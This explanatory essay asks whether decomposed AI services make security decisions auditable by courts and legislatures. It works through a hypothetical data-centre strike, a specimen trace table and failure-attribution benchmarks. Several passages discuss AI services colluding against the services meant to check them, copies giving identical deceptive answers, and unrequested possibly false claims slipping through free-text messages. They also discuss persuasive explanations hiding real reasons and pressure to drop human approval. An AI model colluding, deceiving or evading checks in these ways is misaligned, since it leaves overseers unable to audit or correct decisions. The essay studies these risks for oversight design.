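# Do decomposed AI services make security decisions more auditable to outside overseers?

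## What are decomposed AI services, and what would it mean to audit a security decision?

Decomposed AI services are many AI systems, each doing a limited task, whose outputs people or other systems combine to do something larger. Some writers on AI safety think states should use advanced AI for security in this form, with points where the process stops until a human agrees, rather than as one agent that plans and acts on its own. One argument for this is that outsiders, such as a court or a parliament, could go back over a decision and find out how it came about and who made it.

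The argument holds that decomposed AI services would make security decisions more auditable. A security decision is a decision to watch, restrict, disable or attack someone or something in order to prevent a threat. It is auditable to the degree that a body outside the deciding organisation can establish what the organisation decided, on what grounds and through whom, and whether it followed the rules. Auditability does not measure how wise the decision was.

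### The services proposal

The best-known version of the idea comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). At the time, studies of very advanced AI typically pictured something like a mind, a single system with its own goals that could rewrite itself and act on the world. Drexler started instead from what AI developers build, which is software that performs tasks for people. He argued that this work, carried far enough, leads to "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that together can do whatever a general intelligence could. One of their tasks is building new services, so the collection keeps growing.

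A service in this sense delivers a bounded result to a client, which may be a person or another program, using bounded resources in a bounded time. The standard example is translation, where the service takes text in one language, returns it in another, and is then finished. A first-rate translation program might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology. Drexler accepts this because the bounds apply to the task, not to the knowledge.

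For large jobs, a high-level service divides its task among narrower services and assembles their results, and any of those services may subcontract in the same way. The model is the modern corporation. A chemical company needs organic chemists, financial managers and mechanical engineers, and whoever coordinates them needs only a little of what each of them knows. The coordinator may itself be software, which makes an audit awkward because a program will have determined which service received which information.

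Decomposed AI services can still include agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with the later report, Drexler (2018) was inclined to call a system an agent if it pursues goals, plans and interacts with the world. By that standard, a self-driving car is a useful agent. Drexler argues that agents are optional products. Developers can make one where a task calls for it, but AI capability can grow without a powerful agent at the centre.

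He acknowledges in the 2019 report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He leaves for further study whether interactions among services could make them behave collectively like an agent. If that happened in a security system, investigators would have to determine who was responsible for behavior that nobody had designed.

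Drexler meant all this partly as a forecast and partly as advice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Judging by that issue's title, *My agents are working. Are yours?*, the agents Drexler had treated as optional products were in demand by then. He still gives the advice in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published at about the same time, where he argues that people can steer even superintelligent-level capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

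### Security as a standing service

According to Section 32 of the 2019 report, which applies the idea to the world's physical security, a world that prepares in time need not fall to superintelligent agents, even hostile ones. Preparation starts with a simulated design contest in which red teams look for ways to attack and blue teams work out defences. The simulations give the attackers better kinds of capability and the defenders far more resources. The defenders then deploy the resulting defences before anyone needs them, with computing power and equipment to spare.

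After that, surveillance and security measures continue indefinitely. Surveillance collects enough information to put a reliable upper limit on what an untrustworthy actor could physically do, and security measures prevent the threats it finds. Crude measures might involve strong interventions or tight limits on what people may own, but Drexler presumes that well-designed ones could be milder.

He wants these services to be "impartial, genuinely defensive", and he concedes that the sketch raises more questions than it can explore, including some about law and constitutional order. Section 32 does not assign any court, parliament or inspector to check that the services are impartial. In the report's discussion of biomedical research, he lists regulatory agencies and legislatures under "oversight" and suggests that AI tools could describe research plans to human overseers by their likely effects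 on people, but the security section has no counterpart to this.

Drexler rejects a rival plan in which one AI agent with the right values takes control of the world. He argues that nobody could define those values in a way most people would accept, that nobody could build a system people would trust with the task, and that powerful actors would move first to stop it. A related idea is the pivotal act, a single large action, usually imagined as done with a powerful AI, that permanently removes the danger from other AI systems. Security services would instead run for as long as there are threats. They would involve a long series of separate decisions about particular people and places, and an overseer might want to examine each one.

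### A data centre goes offline

Drexler expects people to keep the large decisions. He accepts that competition will force people to leave split-second tactical choices to machines, as in missile guidance or financial trading. But strategy is slower and has higher stakes, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. In the 2018 talk, he imagines military leaders who state how much harm to civilians and damage to international opinion they would accept for a given impact on the opposing forces, and then choose among the plans the system proposes.

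Suppose a state suspects a foreign data centre of preparing an attack. Three AI services assess the threat, and the process continues only if at least two of them agree that it is real. A fourth service drafts options, which might range from a diplomatic protest to cutting the site's power, and a fifth checks them against the law. The process then stops at the approval point until a named official has read the file and approved one option. A sixth service carries out that option and disables the data centre. Each service leaves a trace, a stored record of what it received, produced and passed on. Some months later, a committee of the state's own legislature asks why the state disabled the data centre.

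Disabling the data centre has features of both a tactical and a strategic decision. It is a single action that may have to be quick, but it could also start a war. Drexler allows for strategies that humans approve in advance and that leave room for prompt action in extraordinary circumstances. Under such a strategy, the official might have signed a general policy a year earlier and never have heard of this data centre. In the case as described, the official approves this action against this site, which is the version most favourable to the argument for services.

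Even so, the committee could still ask whether the three assessing services worked from separate evidence or from the same intercepted message, and whether one of them reached a different conclusion, and why. It could also ask whether the fourth service discarded a milder option before any human saw it.

### What it means to give an account

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complains that the word has come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions, and proposes a narrow meaning that an observer could check. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

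In the data-centre case, the committee is the forum, and the actor is the ministry or the official who gave approval. The actor informs the forum, which questions the actor and then passes judgement. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine or prosecution, or informal, such as a ruined career. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens argues that unless consequences are possible, the actor is merely supplying information.

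Advocates of AI services might offer published or archived traces and approval points as accountability, but neither is enough to meet this definition. Bovens regards openness as a very important precondition, but publishing or archiving a trace does not oblige any particular body to read it, ask about it and reach a verdict. He also distinguishes accountability, which looks back at conduct, from the wider class of controls, which includes orders and other ways of directing conduct beforehand. An official at an approval point who can refuse to disable the data centre exercises control, but is accountable only if somebody else can ask that official to justify the answer.

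How auditable a decision is also depends heavily on who is inspecting it. The engineers who built the six services inspect them to find and repair faults. They have the code and can rerun a component with different inputs. Much of Drexler's case for structured systems, including the claim that they are relatively transparent, concerns this kind of testing. The official's superiors and the ministry's own lawyers inspect to learn whether subordinates followed instructions. They have clearance and authority, but also a stake in how the affair looks. An outside overseer does not belong to the organisation that made the decision and can demand an account from it. A system might be transparent to its engineers and to the minister but not to the committee.

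Courts and legislatures are clearly outside overseers. So are many of the auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen that Bovens calls administrative forums, though he notes that most have few powers to enforce compliance and rely for their influence on the minister or parliament they report to. An inspector who reports only to the minister who ordered the action is barely an outside overseer. Bovens counts the press as an informal forum, but journalists and campaign groups do not meet the stricter description, because they can ask questions and publish but cannot demand an answer.

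Treaty bodies are not on his list, which he says is not exhaustive. They matter here because the people who relied on the data centre live abroad and cannot vote for the committee that is asking on everyone's behalf.

### Five tests

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that accountability mostly happens after the event. It quotes Olsen's (2015) list of what accountability involves: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and to the reasons given for it, and having the means to impose sanctions. Combining this list with Bovens's stages, and applying both to a chain of software with a human in it, gives five tests of whether outsiders can audit a security decision.

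1. The record is complete and true. The committee needs the traces of all six services, including that of an assessing service that dissented, and some ground for believing that nobody altered them or wrote them up afterwards.

2. An investigator can trace causes. Suppose the data centre turns out to have been running weather models. The error may lie in the intelligence, in the way one service read it, or in the rule that two agreeing services are enough. Attribution means identifying the component or person whose act or error led to the outcome.

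3. The human approval reflects judgement. An actor must justify its own conduct, and an official who only pressed a key has very little conduct to justify. Drexler himself says that a decision-maker under time pressure could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and "make a quick, gut choice". That may amount to nominal review, which takes place formally but would not have found or stopped a bad decision.

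4. Overseers have the access and the capacity to look. A committee that may read every file, but has three staff and ten thousand decisions to cover, fails this test as surely as a committee that the ministry shuts out on grounds of secrecy.

5. Overseers can make someone answer. Some person or organisation has an obligation to appear and explain, and stands to lose something if the explanation is bad.

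The last test runs into what scholars of government call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this problem. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, or have the person at the top answer for everyone. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which he thinks is fair only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet. Or it can hold each individual to account for their own contribution. He considers this last approach by far the most adequate morally, and it is the only one that requires the forum to know who did what.

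So an audit can pass the fifth test but fail the second. If the minister resigns and nobody ever learns which assessing service went wrong or why, that would satisfy the definition of accountability but still be a poor audit. The opposite can also happen, when investigators trace the error to one assessing service and can show exactly where it misread the evidence. But the actors in Bovens are officials and organisations. Software cannot lose a career or pay a fine, so the committee would still have to decide whether to call the firm that built the service, the official who relied on it or the minister who put it in the chain.

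## Why would splitting the work make a decision easier to inspect?

Most current AI comes from deep learning, which produces systems whose inner workings are long lists of numbers. People can use the outputs but usually cannot say what those numbers stand for. Drexler accepts this and thinks it would be unwise to assume that future AI will be easier to interpret. But he argues that people can understand a large system fairly well from what enters and leaves each component, even if every component is a black box.

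Drexler describes developers connecting systems they already have, such as a vision system and a planning system, rather than cutting up a finished general intelligence, so "splitting" is a slightly inaccurate term. The connections between the systems exist from the start, and an inspector can examine them.

### What an inspector can learn at the joints

The simplest argument is that a component cannot use a fact that was absent from both its training and its inputs, unless it can infer it. Inference has limits. In Drexler's example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. The same limits apply along a chain of services, because a component cannot pass on information it never had, even in coded messages.

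This could help the committee that wants to know why its government disabled the foreign data centre. If the traces prove that the service checking the law never received the intercepted messages, or anything derived from them, the committee can tell that the messages did not influence the legal opinion without examining the network's internals.

The strength of the argument depends on what information the component already has. A service trained on a large share of all human writing lacks very few general facts, but it can lack the details of a particular case. For example, a model whose training ended in January has no information about a message somebody intercepted in March unless somebody supplies it.

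Drexler also argues that a component's tool calls can be informative. If developers train a component with access to an efficient outside resource, such as a physical model, he expects that it will not develop its own equivalent. It must then call an identifiable tool to use that ability, and an inspector can see the call. He describes this as "a kind of 'mind reading'". A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might set off a warning. Similarly, if one of the three assessing services had called up a map of the local power grid, the committee would have good reason to ask why, because the service's task was to judge the threat and the map is mainly useful for planning an attack on the site.

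Inspectors can sometimes also learn a little about what happens inside a network by training a second network to extract a given kind of information from the first one's internal numbers. If the second network succeeds, the information was there. Drexler limits this to systems that are not "adversarially opaque", so it would be least reliable in the cases that worry people most.

### Separate tests and rival opinions

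Drexler writes that in the services model, the functions that develop new capabilities are "explicit, exposed" and belong to identifiable components, whereas in a self-modifying agent they are hidden. He is describing how AI gets built, but applying the point to how a ministry reaches a decision seems reasonable, at least for testing. Before anyone relied on an assessing service, the ministry could give it a thousand old cases with known answers and count the mistakes, and the committee could later ask for the count. Drexler adds that such results are easier to interpret for a component than for an agent with its own goals, which might have an incentive to behave well only during the test.

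In the student paper *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) argues that programmers can trace a bad result back to the service that caused it, because services exchange outputs through clearly defined channels. Lee does not test how often this would work. She also claims that an error in training one model will not compromise the models that take its outputs, because the models do not change after deployment. This keeps the later models from learning the error, but a mistaken assessment of the data centre would still reach the drafting service, which might then do its own job perfectly on a false premise.

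Drexler proposes to address mistakes of this kind by having services check one another. Engineers building something complicated compare several proposals, send the best to independent reviewers and ask a hostile team to try to break it. This requires reviewers independent of the proposers, and he thinks services can provide them at any level of ability.

In 2023 Drexler developed this into what he calls the open agency model. Generative models, which produce varied outputs on request, propose plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen one in steps, with budgets and schedules. Monitoring leads to revisions. This should appeal to an auditor, because the goal is a written request and the plan is a description that other components must be able to act on. A single agent might hold both internally, in a form nobody can read. Drexler thinks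 that merging planning, decision, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and that any gain in simplicity would be illusory.

In his January 2026 synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes institutions as already following this pattern. No single person understands a whole spacecraft, yet planning teams, decision-makers and operating units get it to the Moon. He concludes that trust can come from a structure in which the whole does not depend on any one component being reliable.

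This works only if the checkers are not in league with the systems they check. In the 2019 report, Drexler sets out when collusion is easy:

- there are few actors;
- it can succeed without all of them;
- they have similar histories and objectives;
- they meet repeatedly and can all see what the others do;
- they all know that these conditions hold.

He argues that good engineering tends to reverse these conditions anyway, which would make collusion fragile. Developers get better answers by querying many different systems and by adding critics, any one of which could expose a deception. They can also start each service afresh for every problem, so that it has no memory of earlier interactions, and give it only the information its task requires.

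The data-centre chain does rather badly on this list. Only two of its three assessing services need to agree for the process to move on, so two colluding services could override the third. Requiring unanimity would let an honest third service stop them, but a faulty service could then block the response to a real attack. A less risky remedy would be to keep the rule of two but require that any dissent reach the official.

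Drexler wants services to see little of one another's conduct, but auditors need a full trace of it. Both are possible if overseers can read the traces and the services cannot. A log open to every service would help the committee, but it would also create one of the conditions that make collusion easy.

### A specimen record

If the ministry kept good traces, the committee might receive something like the following. The details are invented.

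| Step | Specified task | Version | Inputs | Output | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Judge from communications whether the site is preparing an attack | 4.2 | Intercepts 11 to 17 | Yes | 85% |
| Assessor B | Judge the same from power use and satellite images | 4.2 | Power data for March, six images, a summary of intercept 17 | Yes | 70% |
| Assessor C | Judge the same from purchases and staffing | 3.9 | Supplier invoices, job advertisements | No | 60% |
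| Drafting service | Propose responses to a confirmed threat | 2.0 | Findings of A and B | Four options kept, two discarded | None |
| Legal service | Test each option against the law | 5.1 | The four options | Three lawful, one unlawful | 90% |
| Approval point | Approve one option or none | Named official | Three lawful options, findings of A, B and C | Approves cutting the power; refuses a protest and a warning to the operator | None |
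| Operating service | Carry out the approved option | 1.7 | Signed approval | Site offline at 04:12 | None |

The committee can see from this that assessors A and B did not work from separate evidence, because B received a summary of intercept 17 along with its power data and images. If the intercept was a forgery, it may have produced both of the votes that moved the process on. Assessor C disagreed, but its finding reached only the official and not the drafting service, which therefore worked as if nobody had doubted the threat. The official also turned down two milder options, which the committee can ask about at the hearing.

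Suppose instead that one system took in all the evidence and returned a single line recommending, with 85% confidence, that the state cut the site's power. The committee could still question the official and ask how often the system had been right before. But it could not tell from that line whether the recommendation rested on one message or twenty, or whether the system had considered anything milder. It could ask the system for an explanation, but would have nothing to check it against. A single agent that logged its tool calls and drafts would give the committee more to inspect, so some of the advantage comes from logging rather than from dividing the work into services.

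Keeping the discarded options takes deliberate effort. In the open agency model, as Drexler describes it, most of what the generative models produce goes unused in routine operation, which makes sense to an engineer. But for the committee, the two options that the drafting service discarded may be the most interesting items in the record, because no human saw them. Their row in the table is useful only if the ministry kept the text.

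The table also doesn't show why assessor A concluded from seven intercepts that the site was preparing an attack. The committee has the intercepts and the answer, but can't see how the assessor got from one to the other. The 85% is another output, and it is meaningful only if the ministry has test results showing that assessor A is right about 85 times in 100 when it reports 85%.

### Three assessors, one base model

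Developers often make several services by adapting one base model, a large general-purpose system, to different tasks. The open agency model allows this. Drexler stresses that it describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, so large models could perform any or all of the roles. In a related article on "role architectures", Drexler adds that language models can readily play diverse roles. That makes such arrangements practical, but it also means that six services might be one model under six sets of instructions.

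Shared errors make the rule of two less reliable. Suppose each assessor wrongly raises the alarm about a harmless site one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three do so is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If they all make the same errors, the chance is 10%, and the second and third assessors add nothing. The true figure for services with a common base is probably between the two, but the committee could not tell where from a record that two of three agreed.

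In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum posts, Drexler concedes that copies always collude in a trivial sense, because they give identical and possibly deceptive answers to identical inputs. He thinks this matters only in some uses, and that designers can choose systems that differ. In his view, intentional diversity can almost guarantee that AI systems fail to align with one another.

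He also insists that he needs only to show that some arrangements would prevent collusion, because others had claimed that advanced systems will always collude. On this view, describing an arrangement that fails does not refute him. Adam Jermyn, one of those critics, replied on the forum that this standard is unhelpful because people have to choose between approaches and need to know which are likely to succeed. Jermyn thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it.

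Drexler seems right on the logical point, but an auditor still needs an answer to Jermyn's. The committee needs grounds for thinking that these six services checked one another honestly, not just that some six services could have. The table's only hint is that assessors A and B both run version 4.2, but a supplier's version number need not reveal the base model. A specification that named the base model and the main sources of training data would at least let the committee ask whether two votes were really independent, though it would not make the errors any less common.

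### What passes between the services

An interface is the agreed form in which one component passes its results to another. In the table, Assessor A's interface consists of a yes-or-no answer and a percentage. If nothing else can pass, an inspector knows exactly what the drafting service received from Assessor A.

Language models can exchange paragraphs as easily as structured fields. Suppose assessor A had written "yes, 85%" and then added that the site's operators had already ignored two warnings. Its specification doesn't call for this addition, which may be untrue. The drafting service then discards the option of a third warning. An investigator with the full message could find the extra sentence, but would have to read prose instead of checking fields and guess which sentence mattered. The argument from missing information is also much weaker with free text, because the message may include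 almost any information the sender had.

Drexler agrees that messages in human language are not necessarily interpretable by humans. He sees strong advantages in letting systems exchange embeddings instead of words, since these lists of numbers can express more than a sentence can. He suggests that another capable system could probably interpret such messages and explain them to people, but he thinks it unwise to rely on this. He is right, because the committee would be depending on one AI system's account of what a second had sent to a third. In the same discussions, Vladimir Nesov argued that very capable systems might give no outward sign of how they would behave in different circumstances. If so, the AI systems in a group would need tools for reading one another's internals just as much as their human operators do.

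The open agency model puts some pressure on systems to write clear plans. Drexler notes that other components must be able to interpret a plan as actions, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But he says only that humans may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats". Critic components that reject unclear plans would also favour systems that write persuasive explanations, and a persuasive explanation may not give the real reasons for a plan.

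A chain of services can also reach a bad decision even when every message is in order. Drexler himself warns that some combinations of stable components could show "problematic emergent behaviors of unexpected kinds". In the data-centre case, the assessors might be too quick to report a threat because their developers expected somebody to double-check. The drafting service treats a threat as confirmed if two assessors report it, and the legal service checks the law but not the facts. Each service meets its specification, but none is responsible for questioning whether the threat is real.

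Drexler expects developers to learn which designs produce surprises and avoid them, perhaps with help from AI analysis. He considers this easier than controlling a self-modifying agent that might act as an adversary, and that seems fair. But a committee investigating the first failure of its kind could not draw on that experience. It might find the gap by comparing the services' specifications, but the traces would not show any service malfunctioning.

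### The pressure to integrate

The argument so far assumes that somebody builds the separate services with tight interfaces. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) doubts that these services could compete with a unified agent. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe by itself, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can match such an agent.

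Ngo gives the example of writing his own comments on Drexler's ideas. He had to keep an overall impression of those ideas in mind nearly all the time, and the impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how to divide that work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. Judging a foreign state's intentions may well be similarly hard to divide, since the meaning of an intercepted message can depend on the power data.

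Ngo allows that advanced AI might have parts, but he objects to the requirement that humans specify the parts and their connections, or even understand them. Developers were already getting better results from end-to-end training, in which a system learns the whole path from raw input to final output and develops its own internal structure. He remarks that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would too. His objection matters for auditing because an inspector gains nothing from a division into parts whose functions nobody can describe.

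Drexler already grants in the report that end-to-end training tends to produce black boxes, and that if it scaled efficiently to very broad abilities, advanced systems might lack identifiable parts that people can test. He expects it won't scale that way, because focused components learn their subjects in more depth and work in more settings. For instance, a system trained only on roads will seldom encounter a child chasing a ball, but a component that has learned about people more widely will know what children do. He adds, however, that distinct components can still be "deeply integrated" in their algorithms and representations, and elsewhere he treats the degree of integration as a matter of convenience. So even if he is right that the best systems will have components, an auditor could find no clear boundaries between them.

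Ngo also expects pressure to remove the humans. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or another's execution of it, the firm has no reason to keep them, and the services may merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. A ministry has legal and other reasons to keep its official that a firm may lack, but it would face the same temptation to let the services run without one.

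By 2026 Drexler believed that AI was developing as he had forecast. In June 2025 he had argued in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist was becoming a specialised role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that compound systems, which combine several components, have become dominant, and that "agentic" products organise behaviour around tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. To support the first claim, he quotes Berkeley AI Research, which wrote in February 2024 that leading results increasingly came from compound systems. The quotation predates the multi-agent products of 2025 and 2026, and it is about the number of components. A product with a dozen agents that send one another unrestricted text would still count as a compound system. The trend therefore supports Drexler's forecast that AI would have many parts better than it supports the hope that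 the interfaces between them would be bounded.

### Who receives the record

Even a perfect record allows outside oversight only if someone outside the ministry can see it. Drexler mostly has engineers in mind, and he leaves the AI community to decide, as circumstances arise, which transparency and control measures to apply. Lee likewise describes programmers and engineers doing the tracing. Neither claims that if a system's builders can inspect it, a court or a parliament can too, but the argument that services make security decisions auditable depends on that claim.

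Drexler comes closest to identifying an outside overseer when he discusses biomedical research, where he observes that law, regulation and institutional rules typically require human oversight. AI services in that field would report to bodies that already have a right to ask for information.

Drexler's section on security names no such body. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes structured transparency, meaning arrangements that reveal agreed facts while protecting secrets, but mainly so that rivals can check each other's military preparations. A legislature questioning its own ministry is in a different position. Unless a law requires otherwise, the ministry that runs the six services will also decide what they record, how long to keep it and who may read it. It could build the whole chain as Drexler recommends, with diverse assessors and tight interfaces, and still send the committee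 only the time the site went offline.

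## Can an investigator tell which part caused a wrong decision?

Suppose a court orders the ministry to give the committee everything, including the full trace, and the committee learns around the same time that the data centre was running weather models. The committee now knows that the decision was wrong, but it still has to work out which part caused the error.

Computer scientists call this problem failure attribution. When several AI agents have worked on a task and failed, the investigator has to identify from the system's trace which agent was responsible and at which step it went wrong. "Agent" here means any component, usually built on a language model, that takes a turn in the work, so each of the ministry's six services would count as one. The researchers mostly want to help developers repair their systems, but a committee would be asking much the same question. Traces can be very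 long, which is an obstacle for researchers and would be for a committee too, so most of the research tests whether an AI model can read them instead.

### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest decisive error in a failed run. A mistaken action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would make the run succeed, with earlier steps left unchanged and later steps adjusted to fit.

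The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other, Magentic-One, is a carefully designed team of five agents whose runs last 5 to 130 steps. The tasks were questions with known answers, and many required web searches.

Three experts labelled the failures by hand, which took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. To judge a single step, they sometimes had to revisit the websites an agent had used and check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

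Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same agents and steps. They tried three methods:

- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the trace in order and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

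Reading the whole trace at once was the best method for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was the best for identifying the step that caused the failure, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. On the short traces, reading all at once found the right step less often than random guessing. Accuracy also fell as traces grew longer, and on the longest, with more than 90 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in identifying the step.

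The methods did better on a set of failures as a whole than on individual failures. All three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents had caused the most failures. An inspector who reviews a year of decisions might therefore learn which service needs attention, even if the committee could not use the same tools to find out what happened in the data-centre case.

### What current models can find

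Those first scores are out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported results on the same benchmark for two OpenAI models and three Anthropic models. The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The bottom row gives the random baseline that Zhang and colleagues calculated.

| Model | Right agent, short traces | Right step, short traces | Right agent, long traces | Right step, long traces |
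|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |

This is far better than GPT-4o's result, but even the best model missed the failing step in about half of the short traces and three-fifths of the long ones.

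The exact figures are uncertain because the test sets may have been small. All of the models' percentages match what 63 short traces and 28 long ones would produce. If those were the sizes, the 39% is 11 right answers out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. The interval for the 52% is about 40% to 64%, so the two scores alone don't establish that long traces are harder. The earlier results do support that conclusion. A plausible reason is that the decisive error in a longer trace tends to lie further from the point where the failure becomes visible, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

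The scores for naming the right agent overstate how well models can investigate a failure. Gemma 4B, a small open model, named the right agent in 61% of the long traces, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but found the right step in only 7%, so it must often have named the right agent without finding the mistake. Magentic-One's web-browsing agent caused more failures than any of its other agents, so a model can score fairly well by blaming that agent by default.

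To investigate why the scores are low, Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the failing step from the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a trace. For Qwen 7B, another small open model, the probe found the right step in 48% of the short traces and 29% of the long ones. With the best way of asking, Qwen's answers identified the right step in only 14% and 7%. The models' internal computations therefore contained more information about the failing step than their answers did. When the researchers strengthened the connection between the parts of the network that located the step and the parts that produced the answer, Qwen's score on the short traces rose to 30%.

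This finding concerns the model that reads the trace, not the services that appear in it. The probe learned from failures with known answers, which the prompted model never saw, so some of the probe's advantage may come from the extra training. The researchers tested only models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the method may help less with larger commercial models. A committee would need access to the investigating model's internals to use the method, which is a reason to run its own open model.

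Training a model to find the cause of a failure can also improve accuracy. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained one that identified the right agent 81% of the time and the right step 63% of the time. Two general models prompted on the same failures found the right step 23% and 33% of the time. These scores can't be compared with those in the table because the failures come from a different benchmark. ASCon needs labelled failures for training, and a ministry may have few of them. Developers can create examples by planting errors, but AgentTracer, a model trained on such examples, found only 22% of the failing steps in the same comparison.

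Specialised methods can also fail on unfamiliar cases. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that methods which look for particular patterns may miss the responsible agent when a failure spreads in a way that doesn't fit those patterns. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods also tend to pick out small mistakes that later checks could have corrected, and miss the error that made the task fail.

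The committee might do better than these scores on one important case. The specimen record had only seven rows, and a few careful people could read them all in an afternoon. This would be harder if the row for assessor A stood for 200 steps of searching, translating and summarising. The boundaries between services would still help, because the committee could first identify which service's output was wrong and then read only that service's trace. But it would have to identify the right service, and the models in the table often failed to do so even on short traces.

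### What the trace has to contain

The Who&When traces record what each agent produced, but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that in at least 21% of the 184 failures, nobody could reliably identify the part that caused the failure from the outputs alone. They therefore collected 220 new failures with the inputs included, along with a description and a runnable copy of each system.

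An AI investigator that could search the complete traces named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs, the scores fell to 56% and 19%. Without the descriptions of the system as well, they fell to 54% and 17%. In these tests, the investigator knew the correct answer to the original task. When it didn't, it found the right step 26% of the time, even with the complete trace.

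The data-centre record shows why logging inputs matters. If the ministry had logged only the outputs, the committee could not have seen that assessors A and B both drew on intercept 17. A forged intercept would then have looked like two separate misjudgements, and the committee would probably have blamed the assessors.

The investigator could also go back to a suspect step, change something and rerun the system to see whether the result changed. This raised the step score from 30% to 33%. To allow this, the ministry would have to keep version 4.2 of its assessors in working order after replacing it. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so a single rerun would be weak evidence. The committee also can't repeat the official's part of the decision under the original conditions, because the official now knows about the weather models.

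One of the three systems in this benchmark is a single agent with separate modules for planning and using tools. The investigator found the failing step about as often in its traces (30%) as in those of the two multi-agent systems (31% for both). This is weak evidence, because the single agent worked on different tasks and supplied only 44 of the failures. But it doesn't suggest that dividing work among several agents makes the error easier to find when the logs are complete.

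Chen and colleagues also disagree with Zhang and colleagues about what counts as the decisive step. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a later agent, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through. Under Zhang's rule the decisive step is the invention, because it came first, while under Chen's it is the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. In the data-centre case, the decisive step could be assessor A's under Zhang's rule and the official's under Chen's, if the official's job included checking the assessors. Deciding between assessor A and the official therefore depends on what each was supposed to do, which the trace contains only if somebody wrote it down. Even with a shared rule and complete traces, agreement among Chen's expert annotators was at first 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

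### Small gaps in a long record

In the benchmarks, the trace is nearly always accurate. A real record may have errors of its own, and in a chain these add up. Suppose a decision passes through ten links, and the log captures each link faithfully with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it captures the whole chain faithfully is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Although 19 out of 20 entries are true, about 40% of the decisions have at least one false entry. For 95% of decisions to have no false entries, the ministry would need about 99.5% of entries to be true.

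Independence between faults in the log entries is a strong assumption. Suppose each of the ten entries is faithful in 95% of decisions. If one faulty logging program spoils all ten in the same decisions, the whole chain is faithful in 95% of decisions. If the faults never coincide, the whole chain is faithful in only 50%. A false entry may also be harmless. If the log has the wrong time for a satellite image, the committee can still tell that the official saw assessor C's dissent.

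A fairly simple remedy is for each service to log what it sends and for the next service to separately log what it receives. If each log is right 95% of the time and they fail independently, both are wrong about a given link only 0.25% of the time. The chance that this happens in at least one of ten links is about 2.5%. In nearly every other case, a false entry would appear as a mismatch between the logs. The committee would then know which link to investigate, though not which log was right. This works much less well if the ministry keeps both logs on the same server, since a single fault or dishonest administrator could change both.

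### When no single vote was decisive

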